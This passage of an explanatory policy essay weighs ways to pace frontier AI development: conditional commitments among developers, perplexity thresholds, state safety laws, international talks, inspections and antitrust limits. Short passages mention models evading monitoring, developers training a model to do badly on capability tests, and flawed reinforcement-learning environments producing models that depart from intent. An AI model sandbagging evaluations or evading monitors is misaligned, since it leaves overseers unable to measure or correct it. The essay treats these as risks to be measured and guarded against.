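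Any one of the three can block the limit. Suppose C thinks people exaggerate the danger, and values each developer's restraint at only 0.5. If all three held back, C would get 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, so it refuses, and A and B keep racing although both were willing to stop. Similarly, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can take effect only after 44 named states ratify it, and 25 years later several, including the United States and China, had not.

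Now suppose the limit takes effect for those who have signed as soon as two of the three do. A and B can go ahead without C and get 1 each, which is better than 0. But signing now carries a risk, because C could take business worth 2 from each of them, leaving A and B with −1, worse than if they had never signed. And even when all three take the danger seriously, each would rather be the outsider, who gets 4, than the third signatory, who gets 3, so they may all wait for the other two to sign.

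A limit that tightens as more developers join can solve the waiting problem. For example, two signatures could bring in a half-strength limit, with half the benefit and half the cost of restraint, and a third could bring in the full limit. If only A and B sign, they get 0.5 each and C gets 2. C would get 3 by signing, so it signs unless it is the sceptic from the earlier example. The scheme works only if A and B really would accept the weaker limit without C.

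### The proposal of 30 November

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed on 30 November 2026 that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under their proposal the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where it should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

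They suggested perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability p to the word that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, the stage in which rewards teach a model to solve problems and write code.

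Pachocki had argued for this measure eight days earlier and published OpenAI's scores from GPT-3.5 onwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him admitting that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Mowshowitz also quotes a commenter from METR who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power, because much of the recent progress seems to come from using computers more efficiently. Perplexity would reflect at least some of that progress, which a cap on computing power would miss.

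Kaplan replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's plan as limits that each developer could adopt individually. This is looser than a conditional commitment, because the first developer to adopt the limits would act alone until others followed. Kaplan welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but also set out three drawbacks. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises them.

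One problem with a limit based on pretraining loss is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The scores are Anthropic's own, but because loss can rank two models in the wrong order, it needs to be combined with other measures.

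Kaplan also thinks developers could game a cap on pretraining, because they can change training in ways that make the loss look worse while barely reducing the model's ability. The cap would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic trains models in thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

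### What would a usable yardstick need?

Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers, but developers can game them too. A company could submit an early version for testing or train a model to do badly on the test.

Someone other than the developer therefore has to do the measuring. For perplexity, an outside body could keep a secret collection of text and test every company's model on it. It would have to score the models per character, because a model that splits words into smaller pieces usually shows lower perplexity per piece without predicting any better. To test finished models, it would need access to each company's strongest one, including any the company never releases. A limit on releases alone would miss internal models.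 According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's charts include three of these, from August, September and November, and the November one scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

The measure used for a limit should also give warning before a model exceeds it. Loss has an advantage here because developers can use it to forecast a model's strength, while a test of the finished model comes after the company has built what the limit was meant to prevent. A sensible rule would probably apply the limit when either the forecast or the test crosses a threshold. This would sometimes stop a harmless model, and the companies would have to accept that in advance.

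The waiting period that Amodei proposed needs less measurement, because a regulator has to decide only whether a new model is significantly better than the last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates what different delays would achieve, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
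|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The figures are medians of very wide ranges, and the top row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining causes only two or three days of delay because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A waiting period that restricts what a company does with its models may therefore achieve more than a pause that looks larger.

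### What do the state laws add?

A law doesn't need anyone's signature, so a reluctant company within its reach can't block it. Three American states have passed laws for the largest developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe their main duties:

| Law | Start | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
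| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

None of these duties requires a developer to pause. A developer can comply by publishing a framework that allows it to continue in a close race, then following it. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is about 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered, with revenue just over $500 million.

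The laws are more useful as support for other limits. When companies must publish their rules and report serious incidents, each can learn sooner that a rival has broken a promise. An Illinois auditor could also check whether a developer follows its own framework. But the audits start late for companies that think they are close to automating AI research.

Amodei wants federal law to go further and let the government block the training and internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, as well as its release. Lifland agrees but expects bitter disputes over each decision because the science of assessing these risks is immature. The White House has so far preferred voluntary measures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September.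 The accord is shared but doesn't limit the pace of AI development, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

### Britain's compact and the talks with China

Britain wants governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

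The G20 is a good place to try for shared limits because both the United States and China belong to it. But broad principles are the easiest commitments for governments to sign without changing what they do, and neither country signed even those in the A Coruña declaration on military AI. The independent checks will matter most, if they remain in the final agreement.

American and Chinese officials talk to each other about AI. In a footnote, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack or a broken promise, though it wouldn't limit what either side does. The two governments still disagree about which practices are fair. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique. American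 agencies call Chinese companies' use of it industrial-scale copying.

How much a deal with China matters depends on how long a slowdown has to last. Amodei seems to think the right choices at home could make the risks very small. Lifland believes making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. Lifland would pause AI research now to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, so American companies could probably absorb a two-month delay without a deal, but not a delay of several years.

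### What could inspectors check?

| What a limit covers | What outsiders could see | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Buildings, cooling and power supply, from satellite images | What the computers are doing |
| Training runs | Records and chip use, if inspectors get inside | Runs too small or scattered to stand out |
| A model's ability | Test results, if the developer hands over its best model | A stronger version that it keeps back |
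| Use of a model | Logs on the developer's own servers | Anything people do with a copy elsewhere |
| Copied weights | Almost nothing | A set of files on a few disks |

Training runs are harder to spot than many people assumed. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often much less. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, needs only 23 days for 10²⁶. Such a run could take place between other jobs in a building that serves ordinary customers. California's law, as passed in 2025, uses the same figure to define a frontier model, so some leading models may fall outside the definition, although the law also counts later training.

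Inspectors inside a company would see much more than satellites can, including training as it happens. Amodei calls embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, the key step for verifying any promise about pace. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in some banks. This looks feasible between American companies, which share a government and already admit some of the same evaluators. It is much harder between rival states. Khrushchev resisted even a few inspections, and someone inspecting AI development would have to see the files that a spy would most like to steal.

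### Competition law and capture

When competitors agree to hold back a better product, customers lose something they would have paid for, and competition law exists largely to prevent this. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a September lawsuit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at their subscribers' expense. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). As the headline indicates, the Trump administration suspected them of trying to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted that companies requesting both safety rules and exemptions were sincere (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

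AI companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption to work together on safety. The competition lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) sets out both this possibility and the case for clearer guidance. Sharing test methods should be fairly safe legally. An agreement to cap AI capabilities is much riskier because it amounts to an agreement to delay products. If a government imposes the cap, the companies don't have to agree with one another, which is a good argument for legislation over a private pact.

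Critics also fear that the leading companies will write rules to suit themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei proposed a slowdown while Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should police itself. The suspicion is reasonable, but it fits some limits better than others. A cap on the strongest models restrains the leaders and lets everyone below it catch up, which makes it a poor way to protect a lead. It could still suit leaders who want to keep their customers and spend less on the next model. Costly audits would do more to keep out newcomers, though the $500 million threshold in New York's law exempts small ones.

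### Denying rivals chips and models

A government can also try to slow its adversaries without restricting its own developers, by limiting exports of advanced chips and access to the best models. Anthropic has argued that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient of leading models, and mainly have to avoid helping China's government catch up. This strategy doesn't require the rival's agreement or inspections of its data centres. It can also lengthen the lead that lets developers be cautious without falling behind.

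The lead improves safety only if someone uses it for that purpose, and companies that compete with one another at home may use it to race instead. Rivals can also evade restrictions, and did if Kratsios is right that Moonshot got both restricted chips and Fable's answers. McCandlish's figures suggest that training one strong model takes fewer chips than governments may have assumed, although doing the research behind it and serving its millions of users take many more.

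Amodei would keep the export controls while seeking an agreement with China. Lifland would try hard for a deal first and work to slow China down only if its government seemed determined to race anyway. Either approach has a drawback, because China has less reason to let inspectors into its data centres if they come from a country that is trying to limit China's supply of chips, unless accepting them would get it more chips.
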